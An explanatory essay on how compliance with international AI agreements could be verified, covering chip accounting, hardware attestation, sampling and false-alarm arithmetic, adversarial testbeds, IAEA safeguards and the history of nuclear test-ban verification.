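# Testing whether AI treaties can be verified: which demonstrations would count as evidence

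## What an AI agreement would have to verify, and why critics say it cannot be done

An international AI agreement is a set of rules under which two or more states limit or coordinate the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Verification is any process by which those states check one another's compliance. Arms control has often depended on it. States did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had worked out how to verify it, which took decades, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Opponents of limits on AI often argue that no such solution exists for software. Researchers have responded with demonstrations, which are tests, prototypes or exercises offered as evidence that states could check compliance with a rule on AI. How much a demonstration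 proves depends on which rule it would help verify and which step of the opponents' argument it addresses.

Whether an AI agreement can be verified matters in late 2026 because companies and governments have begun to discuss limits. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, with an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a forum for sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China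 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He later said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from their Shenzhen talks contains that agreement, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 30 November the head of Anthropic asked for a government power to halt development, and the leaders of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The same day Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, but the calls for oversight that began in September had still produced no new laws, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted. Neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen understanding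 yet contains a limit on AI development that anyone could verify.

### Chips, models, and the two parties to a check

Developers build advanced AI models on specialized processors called AI chips, usually housed by the thousand in data centers. "Compute" means both the processing work that goes into a model and the chips that supply it. During training, a program feeds data to a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

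A treaty might forbid large-scale training and allow inference, but most chips that run inference can also be used for training, as MIRI's *Summary* points out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and published this plain-language account of its verification research in March 2026.) Counting the chips in a building therefore does not show whether they are used for training or inference.

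AI chips are nonetheless the obvious thing to count because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas data and algorithms fit on a disk and electricity has many other uses. When Harack and colleagues wrote, the largest models required tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Modifying a published model or running a few copies of it costs far less and needs only consumer hardware, so counting chips works much better for large projects than for small ones.

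In computer security, the prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A state that joins an agreement may have to be both. Two cryptographic tools recur in proposals for the exchange between prover and verifier.

A commitment is a short string that a prover computes from a file, such as a training log, using a mathematical function. The prover first gives the verifier only the string. Later, perhaps in a secure facility, the prover reveals the file and the verifier recomputes the string. A match shows that the prover did not alter the file in between, but not that the file was accurate when the prover committed to it.

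Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. The chip signs with a secret key that it stores internally, and the verifier checks the signature against a matching public key. If the chip also has secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software, the signature can also serve as evidence that the chip is running that software. Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full MIRI study behind the summary, identifies protecting the key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts it can forge the report.

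### Three rules a treaty might contain

Suppose first that a treaty forbids any training run above a set amount of compute unless the state declares it. The verifier then has to establish that nobody in the country has carried out such a run in secret. The run could use undeclared compute, so the verifier must look beyond the declared data centers. Developers can already split training between data centers, so the verifier must also work out whether jobs at different places and dates belong to the same model. The threshold also becomes outdated, because better chips and algorithms make a given capability cheaper every year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the policy research institute RAND that has not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that states could keep any fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification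 as a way to oversee the newest systems while others prepare defenses.

A narrower rule would forbid large training runs at sites that the state has declared. The verifier would know where the chips are but would have to learn what they were used for. One method is compute accounting, as described by Scher and Thiergart, in which the operator logs each job, the verifier confirms the logs, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A hypothetical site with 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier confirms 95 percent of them, about 1.1 million are left over, equivalent to running 500 chips for the same period. That is less than what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use, which is thousands of high-end chips over several months. But ten such sites that pooled their leftovers would have the equivalent of 5,000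 chips, enough to break the rule even though the verifier had confirmed 95 percent of the chip-hours at every site.

A third rule might forbid a state to deploy any model that has not passed agreed safety tests. The verifier would need to know that the tested model is the one deployed, since a prover could submit a weaker substitute, and that no untested model is running elsewhere. Querying the public product would establish neither. Baker and colleagues note that such queries miss non-public deployments, such as a disinformation operation, and that a dishonest operator might recognize the test questions and answer them with a different model. The tests themselves may also be inadequate. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them, and better cryptography would not change that.

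Baker and colleagues reduce rules of this kind to four claims that a verifier must confirm: the prover described its declared work accurately, that work obeyed the rules, the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and there is no large stock of undeclared chips. A prover who wants to cheat will pick whichever claim is easiest to fake, so a system is only about as strong as its weakest check. The rule on declared sites doesn't depend on the last claim, but the other two rules do, so even a perfect demonstration at a declared site would leave them open to evasion elsewhere.

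### The objection as an argument

Laid out in steps, the case against verifiable limits runs as follows.

1. States will accept limits on AI only if they can verify that rivals comply.
2. Training and running a model is software work, which leaves no trace that an outsider can see.
3. Rivals will not open their laboratories, so the verifier cannot look from the inside either.
4. Therefore nobody can verify the limits, and nobody can enforce them.

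History supports the first premise, with exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect states to see secret AI violations as a serious threat, because AI's strategic value may be high enough that states demand considerable certainty. That certainty need not be total. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which he considered adequately verifiable, while telling legislators that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." No technical demonstration can refute this premise, and supporters of AI limits mostly accept it.

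Cyberweapons are a good precedent for the second premise. States can develop and stockpile them in secret, which, Harack and colleagues concede, makes robust agreements about their creation infeasible. Large AI projects are harder to hide because they need so much hardware. Satellites can photograph a data center, and states can watch each other's investments in power and chips. But outsiders cannot see the work inside, and Baker and colleagues call it a large leap from locating a data center to determining how its operator uses it. So the premise is false about the existence of big facilities but largely true, for now, about their activity. A demonstration could overturn the claim about activity by showing that chips, cables or power meters yield evidence that the owner cannot fake.

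States are reluctant to open their laboratories to inspectors because a data center may hold model weights worth stealing, users' private data, and military work. The technical reply is that a verifier can get the answers it needs without seeing these secrets. A program that both sides have reviewed could examine the prover's model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, and release only a pass or a fail. Demonstrating this would weaken the premise that laboratories will stay closed, because it would reduce what a state has to reveal. It could not show that any particular government would agree to reveal even that much.

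In theory, refuting either the second or the third premise would be enough to defeat the argument. In practice the two are linked, because most devices that would make computation visible need the host's permission to operate. The last step of the argument also jumps from verification to enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, detects violations and refers them to states for action, mainly through the UN Security Council. A technical demonstration can only provide evidence about detection.

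| Kind of demonstration | Premise it could rebut | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | No visible trace | Chips reveal roughly where they are, even when the owner wants to mislead |
| Usage reports from hardware | No visible trace | The owner cannot falsify a chip's record of its work |
| Proofs of training | No visible trace | A false training history fails the check |
| Network monitoring with re-execution | No visible trace; closed laboratories | Traffic records expose hidden work without exposing secrets |
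| Claims about models with secret weights | Closed laboratories | The verifier learns a fact about the right model and nothing more |
| Data-center inspections | Closed laboratories | Inspectors answer the agreed question while the host shields the rest |
| Searches for undeclared compute | No visible trace | Searchers find chips that a state is trying to hide |

### What three surveys judge feasible, and how soon

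The Oxford Martin, RAND and MIRI surveys all conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. They differ on what is ready and which methods are reliable enough to depend on.

Inspection could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras, and they treat such access as a substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This requires governments to let the inspectors in, and the third premise is that they will not. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to need relatively little preparation too. For Harack and colleagues, the answer depends on the type of agreement. They think states could already verify a joint project with pooled resources, and also a transfer of chips or knowledge if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse. In their view, states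 cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain close to unverifiable even then.

Under the Oxford Martin group's plan for data centers, equipment at the prover's site first produces commitments to the code and data of each job. The prover later reveals that data inside a neutral data center, which the parties build and guard together, and agreed programs test it there without either side seeing the other's secrets. The commitments could come from security features on some existing chips or from new devices on the network. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, but they leave open how difficult, expensive and slow a large rollout would be. Adding new functions to the chips themselves would take several years.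 Scher and Thiergart call the neutral data center "a tall order". They estimate that it would take under two years to design and test one version of a secure add-on processor that operators could fit to existing chips, and that the vast majority of other methods would need years of research.

In a survey for RAND, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features on chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that the party being inspected could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They give no date for that progress.

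These judgments rest on different assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume a hard case, in which developers can train models across scattered sites with little loss, algorithms improve fast, and treaties cover military and intelligence work. Their verifier must therefore monitor small data centers as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues consider only AI work that uses thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on consumer hardware, and acknowledge that dangerous deployment may not need that many. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will but also well-resourced states that try to cheat, and conclude that monitoring may have to extend to relatively small sites. The MIRI and Oxford Martin surveys are more convincing on this point if the treaty must constrain a state determined to cheat, since that state would have good reason to spread its work out.

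Researchers disagree more sharply about methods that rely on people, as three of RAND's six layers do. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective, while Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves. RAND's analysis supports the latter view, because in it the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, and nobody knows either in advance.

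The surveys also disagree about the security features of existing chips. The Oxford Martin group thinks the features that some leading chips already have could be rolled out rapidly. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that they would withstand a well-resourced state. The Oxford Martin survey itself lists research into how well these features resist extremely sophisticated attacks first among its priorities, so the rapid rollout is better read as a possibility that depends on that research.

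The broad agreement among the three should carry somewhat less weight, partly because their contributors overlap. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford Martin survey, and Miles Brundage worked on both that survey and RAND's. All three groups drew on existing literature and conversations with experts, and none tested a complete system against a state that was trying to beat it.

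## Deciding in advance what a demonstration must show

A laboratory that tests a verification method can nearly always report some success if nobody said beforehand what would count as failure. Opponents of a treaty can also answer each success with a stricter demand, as they did for decades in the dispute over a nuclear test ban. Both problems shrink if the parties agree before the test on the rule the method will check, the resources and physical access a cheater is assumed to have, the smallest violation that matters, the required probability of detecting it, the time allowed, and the tolerable rate of false alarms.

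The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most fully developed model. It publishes numerical goals for its safeguards, the measures it uses to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The reasoning behind these goals applies to AI, though the numbers do not.

### The rule, the opponent and the smallest violation

Even terms that sound clear need definitions before anyone can check compliance with them. A ban on "large training runs" leaves open whether further training of an existing model counts, and whether two runs that pass weights between them are one run or two. START I, a treaty to reduce strategic nuclear arms, contains 124 definitions, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*.

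Negotiators also choose limits that they can check. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements of the 1970s between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than warheads because counting warheads would have required on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. An AI treaty that limited chips because training is hard to observe would make a similar substitution. Besides showing that inspectors can count chips, someone would have to argue that the number of chips tracks the danger.

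The choice of opponent matters even more, because a method may catch a careless company but miss a government that owns the building, employs the staff and has time to take the chips apart. Adversarial-grade assurance means confidence that the method still detects cheating when a well-funded state with physical control of the equipment tries to defeat it. The IAEA plans for opponents of roughly this kind. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) lists ways a state might hide a diversion: tampering with cameras and seals, falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, obstructing inspectors, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors counter the borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time. When the agency analyzes how a state could acquire weapons material, it considers only what is technically plausible and does not judge the state's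 intentions.

Most of these tricks have counterparts in a data center, where an operator could borrow chips on counting day or fill racks with boards that don't work. Researchers have not agreed on how to test for them. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists as an open question how to evaluate verification methods against opponents who evade, forge evidence or run hidden work alongside the declared work.

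The IAEA's term for the smallest violation it plans around is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one nuclear explosive after allowing for losses in processing. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. An AI treaty would need an equivalent. The plutonium figure is the same in the agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but a compute threshold would need regular revision. For illustration, suppose that the smallest violation of concern is 5,000 AI chips secretly doing forbidden training for three months, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale use.

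### How likely, how soon, and with how many false alarms

No verifier can examine everything, so it takes a sample. Suppose that a prover hands over a long list of declared items, such as chips with a record of their work, and that a share *f* of the entries are fake. The verifier picks one at random. It is a fake with probability *f*, and if it is a fake, the check exposes it with probability *p*. A single check therefore catches the prover with probability *fp* and fails to do so with probability 1 − *fp*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *fp*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one detection is

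1 − (1 − *fp*)^*n*

With 1 percent fakes and 300 perfect checks, the verifier detects the cheating about 95 percent of the time. If checking a fake exposes it only half the time (*p* = 0.5), the detection rate drops to 78 percent. With 0.1 percent fakes and 300 perfect checks, the rate is 26 percent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

The same number of misused chips is therefore harder to find in a country with more chips. The 5,000 misused chips are 1 percent of a declared stock of 500,000 but only 0.1 percent of a stock of 5 million. Because the detection rate depends on the share of items that were fake, a demonstration that reports "95 percent detection" needs to report that share too.

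The IAEA starts with the detection probability it wants and calculates the sample size needed to reach it. If *N* is the number of items, *D* the number a state would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity, and β the accepted probability of missing the diversion, then the sample is *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up. In a store of 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kilograms. The agency commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent, which would require samples of 11, 32 and 88 containers. It warns that the actual probability of detection can be lower, because an inspector may pick an emptied container and fail to recognize it.

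For AI, that recognition step, the *p* in the formula, is the least certain part. The formula treats each check as an independent chance of catching the prover, but a prover who can forge one chip's report can probably forge all of them in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival has such a forgery and that the checks are otherwise perfect. With 1 percent fakes and 300 checks, the probability of detection is half of 95 percent, or just under 48 percent, and more checks could never raise it above 50 percent because they all share the same weakness. Only people who try to build such a forgery can find out how likely it is.

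A second, unrelated source of evidence does help. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI counterparts and finds that the agency's main strength is cross-checking states' reports, inspectors' findings and open-source information against one another. The sampling formula also needs a complete list to sample from. The IAEA has one because states must report an itemized inventory of the material at each facility. Krawec rates the feasibility of the AI equivalent, a hardware inventory for each data center, as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

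The prover must also fix the list before learning which items the verifier will pick. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators file their data in an electronic mailbox almost as events happen, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. A data center operator could do the same by sending the verifier cryptographic commitments to its logs every day.

The test must also set a time limit for detecting cheating. The IAEA starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the process. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets detection goals of one month for unused plutonium and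 highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A well-prepared state could therefore turn plutonium metal into bomb components in less time than the IAEA's goal allows for detection. According to the research institute FDD (2017), the agency in practice gives more weight to its quantity goal than to its timeliness goal when it assesses its own performance.

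For AI, the time allowed for detection would run from the start of a forbidden training run until the resulting model is usable. If the run takes three months, a verifier that reviews logs every quarter may discover it just as the weights are ready to copy. The time allowed must also include a response, and the Deep Cuts Commission considers responses to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

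False alarms limit how sensitive a method can be. If a check wrongly flags an honest item 1 percent of the time, an honest prover has a 95 percent chance of at least one accusation over 300 checks. Perfect checks would have the same chance of catching a prover with 1 percent fakes. To keep an honest prover's risk at 1 percent across all 300 checks, each check can wrongly flag an honest item only about once in 30,000 times. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability for its statistical tests of nuclear accounts at around 1 percent. It also treats an alarm from a camera or seal as a reason to measure the material again, not as proof that any is missing. A demonstration should therefore include many honest cases as well as fakes, and a procedure for clearing an honest prover after a false alarm.

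### Why a hostile test moves a skeptic

These six choices define a pass. A pass should change people's minds less if a weak method could easily have achieved it. Suppose a skeptic gives a method a 10 percent chance of being robust, and its developers test it with cooperative operators and no attempt to cheat. Perhaps 90 percent of robust methods would pass such a test, and 80 percent of weak ones would too. Out of 1,000 methods like this one, 90 of the 100 robust ones would pass, along with 720 of the 900 weak ones. Only 90 of the 810 that pass would be robust, so the skeptic's confidence should rise from 10 percent to about 11.

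In a hostile test, a red team tries to defeat the method. Suppose 80 percent of robust methods pass and only 10 percent of weak ones do. Out of 100 robust and 900 weak methods, 80 robust and 90 weak ones survive, so confidence that a surviving method is robust rises to 47 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often weak verification methods survive either kind of test, but the gap between the results does not depend on the exact figures. A robust method is 1.125 times as likely as a weak one to pass the friendly test and 8 times as likely to pass the hostile one. Matching one hostile pass would take 18 independent friendly passes, and repeated friendly tests are hardly independent when they all leave out the same attack.

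A success is also weaker evidence if the developer can hide failures. If a developer could quietly commission five hostile tests and announce only a success, a weak method would have a 41 percent chance of producing one to announce. A skeptic who hears of the success should then raise their confidence in the method to only about 21 percent, instead of 47. Developers can avoid this problem by promising, before the test, to publish whatever happens.

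### From prototype to routine use

Demonstrations fall into five grades, according to how much opposition the method has faced.

| Grade | What happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory prototype | The developers make the method work on their own equipment | Whether anyone else can |
| Independent replication | Another team obtains the same result | Whether the method survives deliberate cheating |
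| Funded red-teaming | A paid team with time, tools and physical access tries to defeat it | Whether a state could do better |
| Joint exercise with a rival | States that distrust each other run the method together | Whether the host would behave the same way with something to hide |
| Routine use | Inspectors rely on it for years at many sites | How much cheating they have missed |

A method does not have to move through the stages in strict order. Criticism can start before anything is built. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a high-level design and invites readers to look for weaknesses in it before anyone attacks it in the lab. A high grade on one criterion also does not make up for a low grade on another. A joint exercise between rivals, for example, may be politically impressive but technically undemanding, particularly if the host has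 set up the equipment specially for the visit.

Before the IAEA puts equipment into routine use, engineers validate it by confirming that it meets its design requirements. They must validate the assembled system even if every component has passed, because faults can arise where the parts connect. The agency then decides whether to authorize the equipment, based on whether inspectors can use its results to reach conclusions. As part of that process, agency staff or outside experts review how someone might compromise it. Proposals for AI verification also combine chips, sensors and software from several makers, so testing the parts separately could miss faults in how they work together.

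### A testbed with an independent red team

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes an 18-month project to take an AI verification system to the third grade, at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid Computing sells verification products, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The plan addresses this by having the company build and repair the system while the institute directs the attacks and writes a test plan that the company does not see in advance. Before testing begins, both agree to a publication protocol that requires them to release negative results too.

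The first version covers 16 Nvidia H100 chips in two servers that also handle real work. It has to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. An added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks its basic software and signs its power readings. The processors attest to the software and the model. A special network card restricts and records traffic without keeping its contents. Another machine inside the cluster compares all of these signals with the operator's signed description of the job and issues a receipt. The red team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data through hidden network routes, replace the memory chip that holds the startup software, and tamper with the hardware.

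Of the six choices, the plan handles the opponent best, because it names specific attacks, including physical ones. Its numerical targets are less complete. The targets are an error of at most 10 percent when estimating computation from power use, detection of any unauthorized movement of the chips, detection of network traffic above approved limits, and repair of every serious vulnerability that the testers find. They do not include a detection probability, a deadline or a false-alarm rate. At a larger site with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent error could also hide the work of 10,000, twice the illustrative violation of 5,000. The IAEA faces the same problem at plants that process nuclear material in bulk, where a state could remove small amounts that look like measurement error. Repeating the measurement averages out random errors but not a consistent bias, which a cheating operator would try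 to create.

After a system is patched, attacks on the earlier version also provide little evidence about flaws the patch may have introduced. Lucid Computing itself says that the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the system cannot detect undeclared compute.

The testbed would still fill a gap. Lucid Computing cites a progress review by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, which finds that the underlying algorithms have advanced well but that the security of the machines that re-run work, the installation of network taps and physical audits are all behind schedule. Red-teaming of re-execution has not started. Amodo also has a stake in the field, since it is building a pilot of such a system, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, but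 its review is more credible because it is unflattering to that field.

### Near-certain or good enough

How strict the standard should be is partly a political decision, and American officials argued about it throughout the 1970s and 1980s. President Nixon told his negotiators to seek an "adequately verifiable" agreement on strategic arms. In 1977 Congress wrote adequate verification into the law on the US arms control agency, after the Senate had rejected the House's word, "effective", as more ambiguous. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, officials under Nixon, Ford and Carter considered a treaty adequately verifiable if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, in time for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, argued that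 a cheat could hide only violations too small to matter militarily.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, a stricter test that in practice emphasized on-site inspection, as the Heritage Foundation explains. Eugene Rostow, the first head of the arms control agency under Reagan, wanted verification to reduce ambiguous situations as well as detect threats in time. Others in this camp held that even minor violations matter, because a state that tolerates them loses the credibility to object to major ones. The strictest critics pointed out that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. That is true by definition, and SIPRI notes that no evidence could answer it, because inspectors can't prove that no violation exists anywhere.

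A standard of "adequate" verification could also be hard to defend. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives counted verification as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to more than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. A tenth was only one percent a year, but it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown predicted that a president who called this adequate would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

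Officials also set high standards as a tactic. According to the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, Nixon told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads, although he must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. If critics of AI limits name a passing standard before the test, it is easier to tell real doubts from this kind of maneuver.

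The required probability of detection depends on what verification is for. A government that wants assurance for itself might ask for 90 percent, while 30 percent might be enough to deter a rival that has much to lose from exposure. Even at 30 percent per check, four independent checks in a year give a 76 percent chance of detection, though only if the violation lasts all year and the rival has not found a way to defeat every check.

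For AI, "good enough" is easier to defend as a standard, because requiring near-certainty would rule out almost any agreement. But Brown's double bind may not hold for AI. It relied on arsenals so large that a small secret addition changed little. If AI capability grows gradually with compute, missing a few thousand chips might be just as harmless. But if one secret training run could give a state a decisive lead, or if the resulting model could be copied and run widely within days, the smallest violation that matters could be too small to detect in time. Anyone who calls an AI treaty adequately verifiable therefore has to defend their estimate of the smallest violation that matters, as well as the verification equipment.

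## How the nuclear test ban's standard of proof kept moving

Governments have argued since 1958 about whether they could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. Seismologists have since become far better at detecting explosions, yet the US Senate rejected a comprehensive ban in 1999 and the treaty is still not in force. Supporters of a ban say its opponents raised the standard of proof each time the evidence met it. Opponents say they had found a real way to hide a test. The record mostly favors the supporters' account of the 1980s, and the opponents' account of 1959 and of very small tests today.

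### How seismometers find an explosion, and how a cavity can muffle it

An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does, and sensitive instruments can pick up the waves thousands of kilometers away. Monitoring involves detection, which means noticing and locating an event, and identification, which means working out whether it was a nuclear explosion.

Detection is easier. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes how instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometers away. The signal was about 30 times stronger than the background noise. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

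To tell whether a seismic event was a nuclear test, analysts first look at where it happened. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep, or in too unlikely a place, to be nuclear tests. Analysts then examine the seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, which produces mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the rock sideways. No single indicator is reliable, so analysts combine several. If nobody tried to hide a test, stations outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions down to about 1 kiloton.

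A state that wanted to cheat could time its test to coincide with an earthquake. In one Norwegian recording, a Soviet test of about half a kiloton followed a large earthquake by roughly a minute. The test was invisible at low frequencies but stood out once analysts filtered for higher ones.

Decoupling is harder to counter. The tester sets off the bomb in a large underground cavity instead of packing rock tightly around it, so the pressure spreads over a much larger wall. If the cavity is big enough, the rock flexes and springs back rather than breaking, and far less energy travels outward. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of up to 70, but high-frequency waves by a factor of only 7 to 10.

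### From the Geneva experts to the salt-dome tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They concluded that about 180 monitoring posts, together with on-site inspections of suspicious events, could identify underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. They relied heavily on a single US test in Nevada for their data on underground explosions.

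That autumn the United States conducted more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. Their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, which meant many more earthquakes would look like a 5-kiloton explosion. American officials presented the data in January 1959, and Soviet negotiators resisted reopening a question they thought the experts had settled.

The same year, Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a large enough cavity could weaken a signal by a factor of about 300. A 300-kiloton bomb would then look like a 1-kiloton one, if such a cavity could be dug. Researchers in a program called Cowboy tested the principle with chemical explosives in rock salt. *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite* (Murphey, 1960) compared tightly packed charges with charges in cavities. The instruments were close to the blasts, whereas a treaty network would be far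 away. One method of extrapolating to long distances gave a reduction by a factor of 40 to 100.

The United States tested decoupling with nuclear explosives as part of Vela Uniform, a Pentagon research program on detecting underground tests. On 22 October 1964 it fired a device called Salmon 830 meters down in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi, and on 3 December 1966 it fired a second, Sterling, in the cavity Salmon had left. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* gives the dates and depth, and also covers a similar Soviet pair of tests from 1971 and 1976. *Sterling revisited* gives yields of 5.3 kilotons for Salmon and 0.38 kilotons for Sterling, and a cavity radius of about 17 meters. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes a plan to fire a chemical shot of about 2 tons in the same dome for comparison.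 Sterling's low-frequency signal was about 70 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion of the same size, so its 380 tons produced a signal like that of 5 or 6 tons.

Latter was therefore right that decoupling works, although his factor was more than four times what Sterling achieved. If a cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, scaling up from Sterling shows that a 10-kiloton test at a similar depth would need a cavity about 50 meters in radius. A state would have to dig out some 540,000 cubic meters without anyone noticing. The Office of Technology Assessment considered that infeasible and did not regard decoupling as a credible threat above 10 kilotons. It thought a determined state could decouple tests from 1 or 2 kilotons up to 10 in salt, and smaller tests in either salt or granite.

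Even these measurements later needed correcting. The original analysis suggested that Sterling's signal began to fall off at a quarter of the frequency simple theory predicted, which would have left less high-frequency energy for seismologists to detect. *Sterling revisited* traces that result to a failure to account properly for noise.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 both sides accepted that a comprehensive ban would need some on-site inspections, because seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than results from seismology.

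Suppose that the instruments leave 100 ambiguous events a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test. Three inspections would find it 3 percent of the time, and seven would find it 7 percent. If ten of the events were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 27 percent with three inspections and 53 percent with seven. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious events first, so better seismology could have helped more than four extra visits.

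The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a comprehensive ban failed. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification.

### How a margin of error became an accusation

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Stations around the world could easily detect and identify explosions of that size, so the only technical question was how accurately they could measure the yield. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a journal article with the same title as the SIPRI study. Neither author was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the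 Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that supported a test ban.

Seismologists estimate yield with the equation

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

where *M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants based on explosions of known size. The correction allows for differences in the rock under each test site. Hot rock deep below Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through more easily, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. American scientists already knew how large the error could be. In 1965 they had fired an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada equation put it at 300.

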